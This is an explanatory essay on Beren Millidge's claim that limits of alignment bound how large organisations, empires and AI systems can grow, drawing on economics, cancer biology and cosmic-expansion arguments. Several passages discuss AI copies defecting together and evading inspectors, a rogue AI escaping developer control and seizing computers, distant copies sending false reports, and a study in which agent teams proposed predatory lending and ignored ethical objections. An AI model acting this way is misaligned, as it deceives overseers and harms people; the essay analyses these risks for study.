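# Beren Millidge on cancer, defection and the limits of alignment at scale

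## Why alignment would limit how large an organisation can grow

Beren Millidge is a machine-learning researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, and a co-founder of the AI company Zyphra. On 16 August 2022 Millidge published the essay "The ultimate limits of alignment will determine the shape of the long term future". In it, Millidge argues that firms, states and empires grow until they can no longer hold their members to a common purpose, and that the same limit will determine how much of the universe any one power can control. Millidge returned to the argument in December 2025, in a keynote at a San Diego workshop on the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work).

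The keynote gives the example of a pharaoh who sends troops to conquer land, which yields resources that pay for more troops. Egypt could repeat this until it owned the world if the pharaoh could do everything himself, but he needs a general to lead the army and bureaucrats to run the new province. The general may decide to become pharaoh instead, and the bureaucrats may keep the taxes.

In most writing about AI, "alignment" means getting an AI system to share the goals of its developers or users. Millidge uses the word more broadly, for making any agent act on the beliefs and values of another, so the pharaoh has an alignment problem too. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) must act through someone else (the agent) whose interests differ. Coordination costs are everything a group loses because its members differ in aims or information and somebody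 has to manage the differences. A singleton is a single agent or unified group that controls everything within reach and has no rival. In a multipolar future, many independent powers coexist.

### The premises

The first half of the essay comes to roughly this:

1. The physical returns to scale are nearly always positive. More territory brings more resources, which support larger armies, which take more territory.
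2. Coordination costs are what stops the loop. The largest of them probably come from principal-agent problems, including what Millidge calls organisational cancer, where insiders divert resources to their own growth.
3. Better methods of alignment permit larger entities. Laws, writing, the printing press, the telegraph and centralised bureaucracy each let rulers point more people at one target, and societies that had them conquered the others or forced them to catch up.
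4. AI minds should be easier to align than human ones. A government can control only some of what goes into a citizen's head. A developer chooses an AI's architecture, its training data and its training process, and with perfect tools for inspection could read and edit its thoughts.
5. So AI could raise the ceiling on size, and might remove it.

The essay's second half carries this out to astronomical distances.

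### Coase's question and its converse

Much of this is economics from the 1930s. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist. If prices can allocate resources, everyone could sell their labour job by job and nobody would need a boss. Coase answered that using the market is costly, because people have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces these contracts with one, under which a worker agrees to follow an employer's directions within limits. That suits cases where the employer cannot yet say what will need doing.

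Millidge considers the converse question more fundamental: why is the whole economy not one giant firm? The answer is again coordination costs. A firm that wastes resources can see this from its losses, but a department inside a giant firm gets no such signal. Staff who enrich themselves can also out-compete colleagues who spend their budgets on the mission.

Coase had also asked the converse question, in almost the same words, a few pages after the original one. Unlike Millidge's answer, his doesn't involve disloyalty. As a firm grows, each extra transaction may cost more to organise, the entrepreneur may misjudge where people and materials belong, and labour or other inputs may cost more because small firms have attractions of their own. At least the first two problems would arise even if everyone in the firm were perfectly loyal.

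According to Coase, a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm. This complicates the third premise, because most inventions change both costs. Coase noted that if the telephone lowers the cost of trade between firms more than the cost of management, firms should get smaller. Millidge does not address this in the 2022 essay but accepts it in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026). Firms and states did grow as communications improved, which Millidge explains by arguing that contracts handle a lot of valuable work badly. For instance, nobody can write a checkable specification for original research. Such research needs people who care about the problem, working under someone with the authority to redirect them.

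AI might also make contracts between strangers much better, which would favour small firms. Millidge replies that if contracting between firms and coordinating within them both cost very little, the difference between one large firm and many small ones stops mattering, since thousands of closely coordinated firms would behave like one. That may be true, but those firms would still have many owners, and who owns the proceeds is a good part of what people want to know when they ask whether the future has one ruler or many.

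### How control leaks away in a hierarchy

Small differences in alignment could matter a great deal, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates, so that an order passes down six levels to reach a million people. If 90% of the intent survives each level, 53% reaches the bottom, compared with 94% if 99% survives each level.

The idea goes back to Williamson (1967), who defined control in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. This fraction is multiplied at each step down the hierarchy, so with *n* levels, counting the top one, control at the bottom is *a*ⁿ⁻¹. If each manager has *s* subordinates, the workforce grows as *s*ⁿ⁻¹ while useful output grows only as (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹. With *s* at 10 and *a* at 0.9, each new level multiplies the workers by ten and the output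 by nine.

Suppose each worker costs 60, including a share of the managers' pay, and would produce 100 if every order arrived intact. The firm makes money only while more than 60% of the intent reaches the workers. If each level passes on 90%, the firm can have at most four levels below the top, which is ten thousand workers. At 99%, it can have fifty levels and 10⁵⁰ workers, so there is no practical limit on its size.

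The reason intent is lost therefore matters a great deal, and Williamson's explanation does not really support Millidge's. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, stress that Williamson thought control loss occurs even when subordinates completely share their superiors' objectives. One cause is that information gets garbled as it passes from person to person. Williamson illustrated this with a series of drawings from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person copied the previous person's sketch and, after eighteen people, an owl had become a cat. The other cause is limited attention, because an executive who takes on more of the business must know less about each part of it.

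Suppose, again only to illustrate, that half of the 10% lost at each level comes from self-interest and half from these other causes. Perfect alignment then raises *a* to 95%, and the firm can grow to nine levels and a billion workers, which is enormous but still finite. AI would also reduce some of the other losses. Computers copy messages exactly and can catch errors at every step, so messages need not get distorted as they pass between levels. Limited attention looks harder to get rid of, because a mind at the top of a very large structure still has to choose what to look at, however loyal everything beneath it is.

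Other economists dispute the model itself. Calvo and Wellisz argued that the limit depends on how supervision works, and that hierarchy imposes no limit if employees cannot tell when someone is watching. Marris and Mueller built a model in which firms can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments and go further than Williamson, arguing that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They may be right about human firms, but Calvo and Wellisz's condition is close to what Millidge expects among AIs, which could read one another's source code and internal states at any moment.

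### Do empires fall from within?

Millidge supports the second premise with a historical claim: large empires almost always collapse through internal politics and not directly through an outside threat. Egypt fits this badly. In 570 BC the pharaoh Apries sent a general, Amasis, to calm some mutinous troops. The troops proclaimed Amasis king, and Amasis took the throne, just as in the keynote's story. Yet the kingdom stayed in one piece and Amasis ruled it for more than forty years. A Persian invasion ended its independence in 525 BC, shortly after Amasis died. (Herodotus does tell of a mercenary officer who deserted to the Persians and advised them on crossing the desert, so disloyalty had some part in it.)

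The Mongol Empire fits the argument much better. When the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers claimed the title and went to war with each other, and the largest land empire in history broke up into separate khanates without an outside power forcing it to.

Two cases are weak evidence for "almost always", and Millidge does not offer the count of empires needed to support it. But the argument does not depend on that claim. It requires coordination costs to stop growth, and an empire that stopped growing for that reason can still fall to an invader.

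A more serious omission is that rivals also stop growth. Millidge says in the keynote that when one party starts to take over, the others have reason to band together against it. Having loyal generals does not remove this external limit. Easier coordination might even strengthen it, since it would also help rivals form coalitions.

### What "positive returns" has to mean

Millidge also says in the keynote that most returns in the real world seem to be diminishing, which is compatible with the first premise. The remark concerns returns to intelligence and is meant to cast doubt on the idea that one AI could improve itself into dominance. Adding more of one input while the others stay fixed usually helps less each time, as with fertiliser on a field, but doubling the whole farm increases every input together. A diminishing return is also still positive, so growth remains worthwhile until some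 drawback outweighs the gain.

But positive returns alone are not enough for one empire to take over the universe. If doubling everything exactly doubles the output, one large empire does no better than two half its size. Large and small empires grow at the same rate, so their shares stay the same. For one to absorb another, size must bring a more than proportional advantage, or the stronger side must be able to take what the weaker one has. Size clearly does bring such an advantage in some cases: large producers spread fixed costs over more output, and networks gain value as they gain members. But it would not be safe to assume this everywhere, and Millidge's argument depends on it over a very wide range of sizes.

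### What remains once values match

The fourth premise concerns people aligning AIs, and it assumes inspection tools that no laboratory has. Developers have far better access to an AI's mind than any ruler has to a subject's, but the AI may be able to outthink them. However, the argument about size only requires the parts of an AI organisation to be aligned with one another, not with their developers, and copying might achieve that easily. In the keynote, an AI in the pharaoh's position sends a copy of its own mind in place of the general. An AI that had escaped its developers' control could do the same.

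Others had this idea before Millidge. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI's modules, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole system, so the AI could avoid many of the inefficiencies of large human enterprises. Carl Shulman had earlier discussed "superorganisms" made of emulated human brains. The closest precursor is Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), which imagines a company whose workers are all AGIs trying to do what the CEO wants. Such a company would avoid nearly all the costs that come from differing values, such as auditing, office politics and trades that fail because neither side trusts the other. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run the entire economy, and thought some countries might nationalise everything under one AGI to out-compete the rest.

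Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found this compelling but doubted that shared values would remove every coordination problem. In Shah's experience of large companies, the trouble was usually that the company's plan was too big and complicated for an employee to understand easily, and seldom that employees were disloyal. Explaining the plan to loyal AIs might take a lot of work too. Dai answered with the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to run each division as if it were a separate company, under a CEO who steps in only when coordination would clearly help. Shah objected that divisions inside one firm no longer face outside competitors, so the firm loses the information that comes from watching rivals succeed or fail. Dai thought separate accounts for each division would supply that information. Shah pointed out that a division with a monopoly has no obvious replacement, however bad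 its accounts look.

By the end Shah had moved towards Dai's view and agreed that principal-agent problems were probably much larger than the other costs. Dai was still not certain, because Hanson had said that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. Dai asked Hanson what the other factors were and got no answer. Shah and Dai were both well informed, but they were comparing intuitions without measurements, so the split between the two kinds of cost remains about as open as the invented half-and-half above. Shah also pointed out that, whatever the costs, the law already stops many mergers that companies want. Dai expected competition between countries to weaken such laws over time.

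Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a lower bound on how much agents must communicate to reach agreement. In the paper's model, *N* agents with different initial beliefs and private information exchange messages about *M* objectives. They continue until, with high probability, any two agents' estimates for each objective differ by no more than a small amount ε. In some cases, every possible procedure requires at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits of communication. Doubling the number of agents quadruples this minimum, and extra computing power does not reduce it.

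Real groups could find agreement harder than the theorem implies, because it assumes that agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, send their messages without noise and never lie. But the theorem may also overstate the difficulty, since it covers worst cases built for the proof and requires every agent to agree with every other, which no hierarchy attempts. The amount of communication required may also be manageable. With a million agents, one objective, a tolerance of one part in a thousand and the formula's unspecified constant set to one, the total is about ten trillion bits, or a little over a terabyte, which would not hold back an organisation of a million AIs.

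Alignment becomes impractical when there are very many objectives, or when the agents start from different beliefs about a very large set of possible situations. For one broad class of procedures, Nayebi shows that the bound includes the number of situations multiplied by the distance between the agents' starting beliefs. Fresh copies of a single mind start with the same beliefs, so this term doesn't affect the pharaoh's copies, though it does affect mixed groups. A large number of objectives is harder to avoid. Nayebi recommends settling on a small set of values, and if the bound is any guide to real organisations, those with only a few objectives will be the easiest to keep aligned at great size.

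## Cancer as defection inside a larger whole

Organisational cancer, as Millidge describes it in the 2022 essay, comes from disloyalty, whereas communication overhead would burden even a perfectly loyal organisation. The cancer spreads much as a trait spreads under natural selection. Suppose two department heads have equal budgets. One spends everything on the organisation's mission, and the other spends part of the budget on hiring allies and lobbying for more money. The second department is larger at the next budget round, so its head can spend more on allies and lobbying. After enough rounds, people like the second head run most of the organisation.

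Competition from outside limits the process, because an organisation that wastes too much on its insiders loses to rivals that waste less. Those losses come late, so Millidge expects the insiders to take more than the organisation can sustain, and the organisation to collapse. A younger organisation with less of this waste replaces it and eventually collapses too. Without competitors, nothing stops the insiders from growing until they consume almost everything.

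Suppose, to use invented numbers, that defectors start as one member in a million and grow 5% faster than everyone else each round. They take about 189 rounds to reach 1% of the organisation but only about 94 more to reach half of it, at round 283. If rivals destroy any organisation that is one-fifth defectors, this one lasts about 255 rounds. Inspectors can hold the defectors' share constant by removing just under 5% of them each round. If they remove only 4%, defectors still reach half the organisation, but after about 1,730 rounds. At 6%, the defectors' share shrinks towards zero.

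This calculation does not depend on the organisation's size, provided that inspection grows in proportion to membership. A larger organisation starts with more defectors, but they make up the same share of its members, and the same rate of removal contains them. Organisational cancer therefore need not limit size, but it does if inspection gets worse as the organisation grows, or if defectors protect one another or recruit the inspectors.

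### Super-minds and mind cancer

In the 2022 essay, Millidge uses "cancer" only for people and factions, and never mentions cells. The comparison with a body comes from the 2025 keynote, in which Millidge suggests that AI minds might join into "super-minds", much as single cells once joined to form animals. The joined minds could then specialise far more than people can, as a liver cell does the liver's work and leaves everything else to other cells.

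Millidge gives several reasons why AIs may cooperate better than people. Humans have to put their thoughts into language, whereas one AI could pass its internal state directly to another. (This should be easy between copies of one model, but models with different training represent things differently and would need some kind of translation.) AIs could also remember every past betrayal, and since they need not die, they have no last round in which to cheat without consequences. If they could inspect one another's thoughts, deception might be nearly impossible.

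AIs might merge. A reader of the talk gave the example of a large mind that wants only paperclips and a small one that wants only staples and has 1% of the bargaining power. They could combine into a mind that gives paperclips 99% of the weight and staples 1%. Both might prefer this to a fight, and merging would leave no separate party to defect.

Mind cancer occurs when some minds inside a super-mind stop working for the whole and start reproducing for themselves. Alignment is then the super-mind's defence against cancer. Millidge said this part of the talk was speculative and not worked out in much depth.

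The union might also be temporary. Slime moulds live as single cells, gather into one body to reproduce, and disperse again, and Millidge thinks AI minds might do the same. Leaving would then be normal behaviour rather than defection, but cheating could still occur. In the best-studied slime mould, *Dictyostelium*, roughly a fifth of the cells die to build a stalk that lifts the others, and some strains make up more than their share of the survivors.

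### How a body restrains its cells

In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, Athena Aktipis, who studies cooperation at Arizona State University, explains cancer as cheating by cells, without implying that they intend it. Healthy cells share nutrients, do specialised jobs, hold back from dividing and die when the body needs them to. A mutant cell that does none of this leaves more descendants than its neighbours, so its line spreads through the tissue.

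Bodies have several defences against cancer. A cell normally divides only when it receives growth signals from its neighbours. When a cell shows signs of damage, a gene called TP53 halts division and starts repairs. If the repairs fail, the gene makes the cell kill itself. The immune system destroys many of the abnormal cells that remain.

Another protection comes from the way bodies begin. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze and colleagues, 2022) notes that all of an animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg. They therefore start with the same genes, and a liver cell that never reproduces outside the body still helps those genes into the next generation. Apart from a few contagious kinds, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, cancers die with their hosts, and the offspring start without them. In Millidge's account of organisations, the replacement of old firms by younger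 ones gives similar protection, though new firms hire people who learned their habits in the old ones.

Cancer cells can also help one another by producing growth factors that other cancer cells use and molecules that hide the group from the immune system. Aktipis cites a finding that clumps of tumour cells in the blood are 23 to 50 times as likely as single cells to start new tumours. The worked example assumed that inspectors catch the same share of defectors however many there are, which looks too optimistic if defectors shield each other like this.

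### Do larger animals get more cancer?

If every cell carried the same risk of cancer, a whale would get far more cancer than a mouse. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that this does not seem to happen, and biologists call the puzzle Peto's paradox. It bears on Millidge's argument because a humpback whale is a society of quadrillions of cooperating cells, so comparing cancer rates across species shows whether defences against cancer can keep up with size.

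Vincze and colleagues found no link between body size and cancer deaths across 191 mammal species, but two studies in 2025 found that larger species get more cancer. Compton and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species. Tumours overall were more common in heavier species, but malignant tumours were more common only after the researchers adjusted for the length of pregnancy. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species from the same records with a different statistical model and found the increase in malignant tumours without that adjustment. For birds and mammals, their estimate implies that a species 1,000 times heavier has about 2.4 times as much malignant cancer, with a plausible range of about 1.2 to 4.6.

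That increase is much smaller than Peto's reasoning predicts. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, therefore argues that the new results do not refute the paradox. If risk simply rose with the number of cells, the heavier species should have about 1,000 times as much cancer, so each of its cells must be roughly 400 times less likely to start one. Larger animals also tend to live longer, which should raise their risk further. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, describes a simple model in which doubling an animal's lifespan multiplies its risk by 64. Lynch concludes that the paradox is false in the strict sense, since size does matter, but true in the looser sense that large animals get much less cancer than their size would suggest.

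Exactly how cancer risk changes with body size is still uncertain. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven datasets and found that malignant tumours are slightly more common in larger mammals, while deaths from cancer are slightly less common. They consider the question unresolved, partly because pathologists have examined only a few dozen animals of most species, nearly all from zoos. But no serious estimate comes close to the thousandfold increase.

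Different lineages evolved different defences. Elephants have 40 copies of their version of TP53, while humans have two. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) reports that bowhead whales appear to rely more on repairing their DNA.

Cancer defences can lag behind changes in body size, as they have in large dogs. People bred these dogs much faster than such defences usually evolve, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (2026) reports that cancer is the only cause of death studied so far that becomes more common with breed weight. Defences can also lag when a lineage shrinks. In *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, Erten, Tollis and Kokko (2025) modelled a lineage that shrank from a 221-kilogram dinosaur to a bird of less than a kilogram. If defences reduce fertility and mutations that weaken them are rare, the bird keeps more protection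 than it needs and so has fewer young.

This gives Millidge's argument some support. A body can grow enormously despite the risk of defection, but its parts have to become more reliable as it grows. An empire can't do this, because it can't recruit citizens who are 400 times as loyal. An AI developer could perhaps make its agents more reliable, but one who adds agents faster than safeguards would be in the same position as the dog breeder.

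There are two reasons for caution. These defences evolved over hundreds of millions of years, through selection against bodies in which they failed. A body also needs to suppress cancer only long enough to reproduce, whereas a super-mind that intends to last for ever would have to suppress it for ever, without a fresh start each generation.

### Where AI copies differ from cells

An AI has some protections that no cell has. Engineers can compare a copy with a trusted original bit by bit, and restore it from a backup if anything has changed. AIs also need not copy themselves, as cells do. If a central system decides how many copies to run, a copy would have to get control of some computers before it could make more of itself. An organisation built this way would have few of the mutations that start a cancer and little of the competition to reproduce that spreads it.

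However, the check works only on the parts that are supposed to stay fixed. An AI that learns from its work has to change, and comparing files can't show whether a change is useful learning or corruption.

Identical copies of an AI can also fail together. When one cell turns cancerous, its neighbours are usually healthy, but a situation that led one copy to defect would probably lead every other copy in that situation to defect too. Inspectors that are copies of the same AI might see nothing wrong. A tumour gets past the immune system by trial and error, whereas a capable AI could work out how the inspections operate and wait for a chance to evade them.

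Copying doesn't guarantee loyalty either. If a pharaoh who mainly wants to sit on the throne copied himself, the copy would want to sit on it too. Copies get along much more easily when they want the same thing for the world than when each wants something for itself. Like the pharaoh, a rogue AI would also benefit from being able to copy itself. A corrupt official needs accomplices who may betray him, but an AI that has seized some computers can fill them with copies that share its plan.

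Occasional defection by single members looks easier to control among AIs than among cells, but sudden defection by nearly all members at once looks like a greater danger.

### Smaller selves, cancers and coups

In *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, Lyons, Pio-Lopez and the Tufts University biologist Michael Levin (2026) write that cancer cells "just have smaller selves", rather than being unusually selfish. They use the term "cognitive light cone" for the size of the largest goal that a system can pursue. A lone cell regulates things like its own acidity and food supply. Cells in a tissue exchange electrical signals through channels called gap junctions, and together they can do what no single cell could, such as regrow an axolotl's leg to the right shape and then stop. A cell that loses this connection falls back on the goals of its single-celled ancestors and treats the rest of the body as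 surroundings to exploit.

They cite evidence that physical barriers between cells can promote tumours without earlier genetic damage, and experiments in which changing the electrical signals prevented or reversed tumours. If they are right, the remedy for some cancers is to reconnect the cell, whereas Aktipis puts more emphasis on detecting and destroying it. The corresponding choice in an organisation is whether to explain to a department head what the department is for or to fire that person.

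The two accounts are easier to combine than this suggests. A cell may well begin to behave abnormally because it has lost contact with its neighbours. But once it divides faster than they do, its descendants will spread regardless of the original cause, and reconnecting a few of them may come too late to stop them.

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the AI company Softmax, says that "organic" alignment fails like cancer and "hierarchical" alignment fails like a coup. Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes hierarchical alignment as an AI obeying a person or a set of rules, and organic alignment as the members of a group coming to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing, as cells do. Both failures occur in Millidge's Egypt, where the general who makes himself pharaoh stages a coup and the bureaucrats who keep the taxes are closer to a cancer.

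Softmax prefers organic alignment because obedience works only while the person or rules in charge are right. Softmax argues that whoever or whatever is in charge is more likely to be wrong when the subordinate is cleverer, so hierarchical alignment works worst when an AI is strong and alignment matters most. Softmax also points out that evolution has usually aligned living things organically. That is weak evidence, since evolution cannot design anything from the top down, so the alternative was never fairly tested. Shear accepts that an organic system also needs something like an immune system. A critic replied that if attack is much easier than defence, the immune system will only provide a false sense of security.

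Shear adds that an AI trying to become a singleton has already turned cancerous, because cancer grows endlessly. For Millidge, a singleton results when the defences against cancer work perfectly. Both claims can be true because Shear and Millidge have different wholes in mind. An AI with no defectors inside it could still be a cancer in the civilisation around it.

### When aligned agents form an organisation

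Researchers have begun to test what happens when aligned AIs work in groups. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on twelve tasks. Ten tasks asked a simulated consultancy for business advice, in situations based on cases where US regulators had penalised real companies. The agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst and emailed each other. The other two tasks asked a software team to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The study covered five models, all released in 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

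On the consultancy tasks, working as a team raised Opus 4.1's business score by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered its ethics score by 0.48. The ethics score measured how well the advice fitted the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In one task, which Shen and colleagues describe on Anthropic's alignment blog, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

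Single agents refused more often, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. The gap also appeared when human raters, rather than the AI grader, judged 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from. They gave the teams an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72.

This failure differs from defection because none of the causes that Shen and colleagues found involve an agent enriching itself or building a power base. The teams also served their clients' stated goals better than the single agents did. The failure came partly from dividing the work. An agent assigned only to search the web or project revenue did not consider whether the whole plan was ethical, while a single agent saw the whole plan. This resembles the control loss that Williamson expected even among loyal subordinates, and it fits Levin's picture of parts whose goals have shrunk to their own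 scale.

Some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Other agents ignored them and then left them out of later messages. A body similarly protects itself by isolating cells that do not cooperate, but here the isolated agents were the ones upholding the principles. Better defences against defection would not have helped, because they protect whatever aim most of the group is pursuing.

The result also counts somewhat against the pharaoh's plan of sending a copy. Every agent in a team was the same model, yet different instructions made the copies behave differently. The test was limited because the agents communicated through emails and work tickets and had nothing like the shared mind states that Millidge imagines.

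GPT models showed no general ethics gap between single agents and teams, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task, both single agents and teams recommended less misinformation than before, but the gap stayed at 0.14.

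## Distance, drifting copies, and one ruler or many

Inspectors can stop defectors only if they learn about them in time, which they can't do across astronomical distances. In the 2022 essay, Millidge calls distance, or communication time, the fundamental constraint in the universe. If nothing travels faster than light, a message to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years, and messages to the farthest galaxies that probes could reach would take billions.

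Holding that whole region to one aim would require what Millidge calls zero-shot alignment, which means making an agent that keeps to your aims indefinitely without later correction. The agent would have to do this as an independent superintelligence, even while gathering the matter and energy of whole galaxies.

Millidge argues that if zero-shot alignment is possible, an entity gets positive returns to scale and loses nothing to coordination, so one entity eventually dominates the universe. If it is impossible, the values of distant copies gradually diverge from the original's, and nobody is near enough to correct them. The universe then fills with agents pursuing different goals in separate regions, even if they all descend from one ancestor. The faster values diverge, the smaller each region will be.

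### How fast a large mind can think

One very large mind would avoid the need for copies, but it would think slowly. As Millidge pointed out in the keynote, a thought that involves the whole mind takes at least as long as light takes to cross that mind. Light crosses the Earth in about a twenty-fifth of a second, so a computer the size of the planet could think at roughly human speed. A Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors and computers around a star, might complete one thought every few minutes. A mind that stretched to Alpha Centauri, a little over four light-years away, would take years to complete each one.

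The parts of such a mind could still think quickly on their own. A signal takes about 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, long enough for a part 300 kilometres across to send a million signals, one after another, from one side of itself to the other. The mind would resemble a large firm with a slow head office and fast branches, and its parts might begin to diverge within a single solar system.

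To settle Alpha Centauri, a Dyson sphere would therefore have to send a successor that thinks for itself. Millidge said that an AI's skill at aligning its successors would determine how far its realm could spread. The AI could exchange only a few thoughts over billions of years with a probe billions of light-years away. If it expected the probe to diverge, the AI might not send it, since the AI would gain nothing from the conquest. In the essay, by contrast, entities expand past the limit and then break up.

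### How large a region could stay aligned

A simple calculation, which is not Millidge's own, illustrates how the size of a region depends on drift. Suppose the original must correct each copy within *T* years after the copy starts to drift. News of the drift has to reach the original and the correction has to travel back, so the copy can be at most *T*/2 light-years away. The region's radius is 500 light-years if *T* is a thousand years and 500,000 light-years if *T* is a million years, which is enough to cover the Milky Way but not to reach Andromeda.

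Drift that is ten times slower allows a region with ten times the radius and a thousand times the volume. The number of stars grows by less, because the Milky Way's main disc is only roughly a thousand light-years thick. Expanding the radius from 500 to 5,000 light-years would bring in about 150 times as many stars.

In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the research organisation Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did by ship between England and Australia. Light travels only a quarter of a light-year in that time, so an empire with the same limit could not govern even one other star.

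A copy also has to accept the correction. One that controls a star system could ignore the message or send home false reports. Correction therefore depends most on how long the copy stays honest and willing to take orders. Its designers might be able to protect those traits better than the rest of its values.

*T* may also depend on how much a copy thinks. If drift comes from thinking and learning, a copy that runs a thousand times slower should drift a thousand times less in a century. An AI could extend its reach by keeping distant copies mostly inactive, but those copies would do little with their galaxies and defend them badly. This would not work everywhere, because the expansion of space will eventually stop messages from reaching the most distant settlements.

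### The paperclip maximiser's own alignment problem

The standard example of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its makers failed to give it the goals they intended. Millidge points out in his third footnote that it can rule the universe only if humanity fails to solve alignment and the maximiser then solves it for its own copies, keeping all of them committed to paperclips, including those billions of light-years away.

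A paperclip maximiser would be cleverer than its makers, and its alignment task looks easier than theirs. They had to put human values into a new kind of mind, while it only has to copy a mind that already wants paperclips. But if zero-shot alignment is impossible for everyone, no paperclip maximiser can keep the whole universe working toward its goal.

*Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult* applies the same reasoning to smaller tasks. An AI that wanted to control many people's brains with tiny robots would probably have to delegate the work to local systems, which would need enough independence to have their own aims. If the AI couldn't align those systems, that would limit how powerful it could become.

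A commenter objected that alignment probably comes in degrees, with better methods letting an agent delegate safely to more powerful systems. A respondent agreed but noted that if alignment is slightly harder than expected, people may fail to align their first AGI, which could be disastrous for them, while the AI would lose only a little of its power. A misaligned superintelligence would be bad even with reduced powers. The footnote is therefore little comfort to anyone on Earth, where messages take a fraction of a second and distance would hardly hinder the AI.

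### Would a stored goal keep its meaning?

Millidge assumes that correction is impossible across astronomical distances, but a probe could carry the means of correction with it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted in 2022, argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

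The argument begins with how an institution stores its goal. It can keep many copies and repair any copy that disagrees with the majority. If errors in the copies are independent, the chance that most are wrong falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Suppose each copy of one digit has a 1% chance of being wrong. The majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in ten thousand, and the majority of eleven less than once in a billion.

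Written instructions don't cover every case, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about new technologies. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind that understands the goal. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy, which would have had no chance to drift. It could give several copies different briefings and compare their answers. It could also reset its working AIs often and have more reliable AIs supervise them. Every expedition could take this system along, so colonies in different galaxies could stay loyal without contact.

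The weak point is that even a perfectly preserved mind has to learn about the case it is handling. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this learning may change the concepts used to express the goal.

Suppose the goal is to protect human life, and the stored mind wakes in a colony where people often copy themselves and merge the copies. It has to decide whether a merger kills anyone. Identical minds with identical briefings would agree, but colonies with different histories would brief them differently, so the minds could reach incompatible answers even if their stored data had not changed.

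Within one solar system, a central interpreter could settle the question for everyone. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour this arrangement for complicated goals, because separate interpreters are more likely to develop different values and come into conflict. They recognise that the speed of light limits it, so it is least useful over the distances that concern Millidge. An institution could instead avoid troublesome questions and, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology. That might keep a colony loyal but leave it defenceless against neighbours that kept learning.

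Finnveden and colleagues consider the case for storage solid and the case against drift somewhat less certain. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. Whether stability is possible probably depends on the goal. "Make paperclips" needs much less interpretation than "do what our founders would have wanted", so zero-shot alignment may be possible only for simple goals.

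Drift might not produce variety either. Finnveden and colleagues mention that institutions taking philosophy seriously might converge on similar behaviour from very different starting points. In that case, colonies could all abandon their original goal and still agree with one another.

### A ruler with no rivals

A singleton has no competitors to limit its organisational cancer. Unlike an animal that dies of cancer, it also has no relatives to carry on after it, so losing to the cancer once would be final.

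Over very long periods, even a tiny constant risk of collapse makes collapse almost certain. If a singleton has a one-in-a-million chance of collapse each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is about 1 in 22,000. But the risk might fall over time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that a government secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. If the risk is 1% in the first of these periods and halves in each later one, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

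Robin Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that one lasting failure can negate every other success, and that the problem gets worse as colonies multiply and spread apart. For the total risk to fall, the risk from each colony has to shrink faster than the number of colonies grows. But if nobody can conquer a defended star system, a rebellion in one system would stay local, and the singleton would lose only that system.

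Wolf Tivy, an editor at Palladium magazine, goes further in *God Hates Singletons* (2023), arguing that no singleton can hold together. Tivy's best argument returns to the problem of stored goals. Every set of values rests on assumptions about the world, and a ruler who transforms the world undermines those assumptions. Tivy's example is liberty, which was a clear idea in eighteenth-century America and has become ambiguous through its own success.

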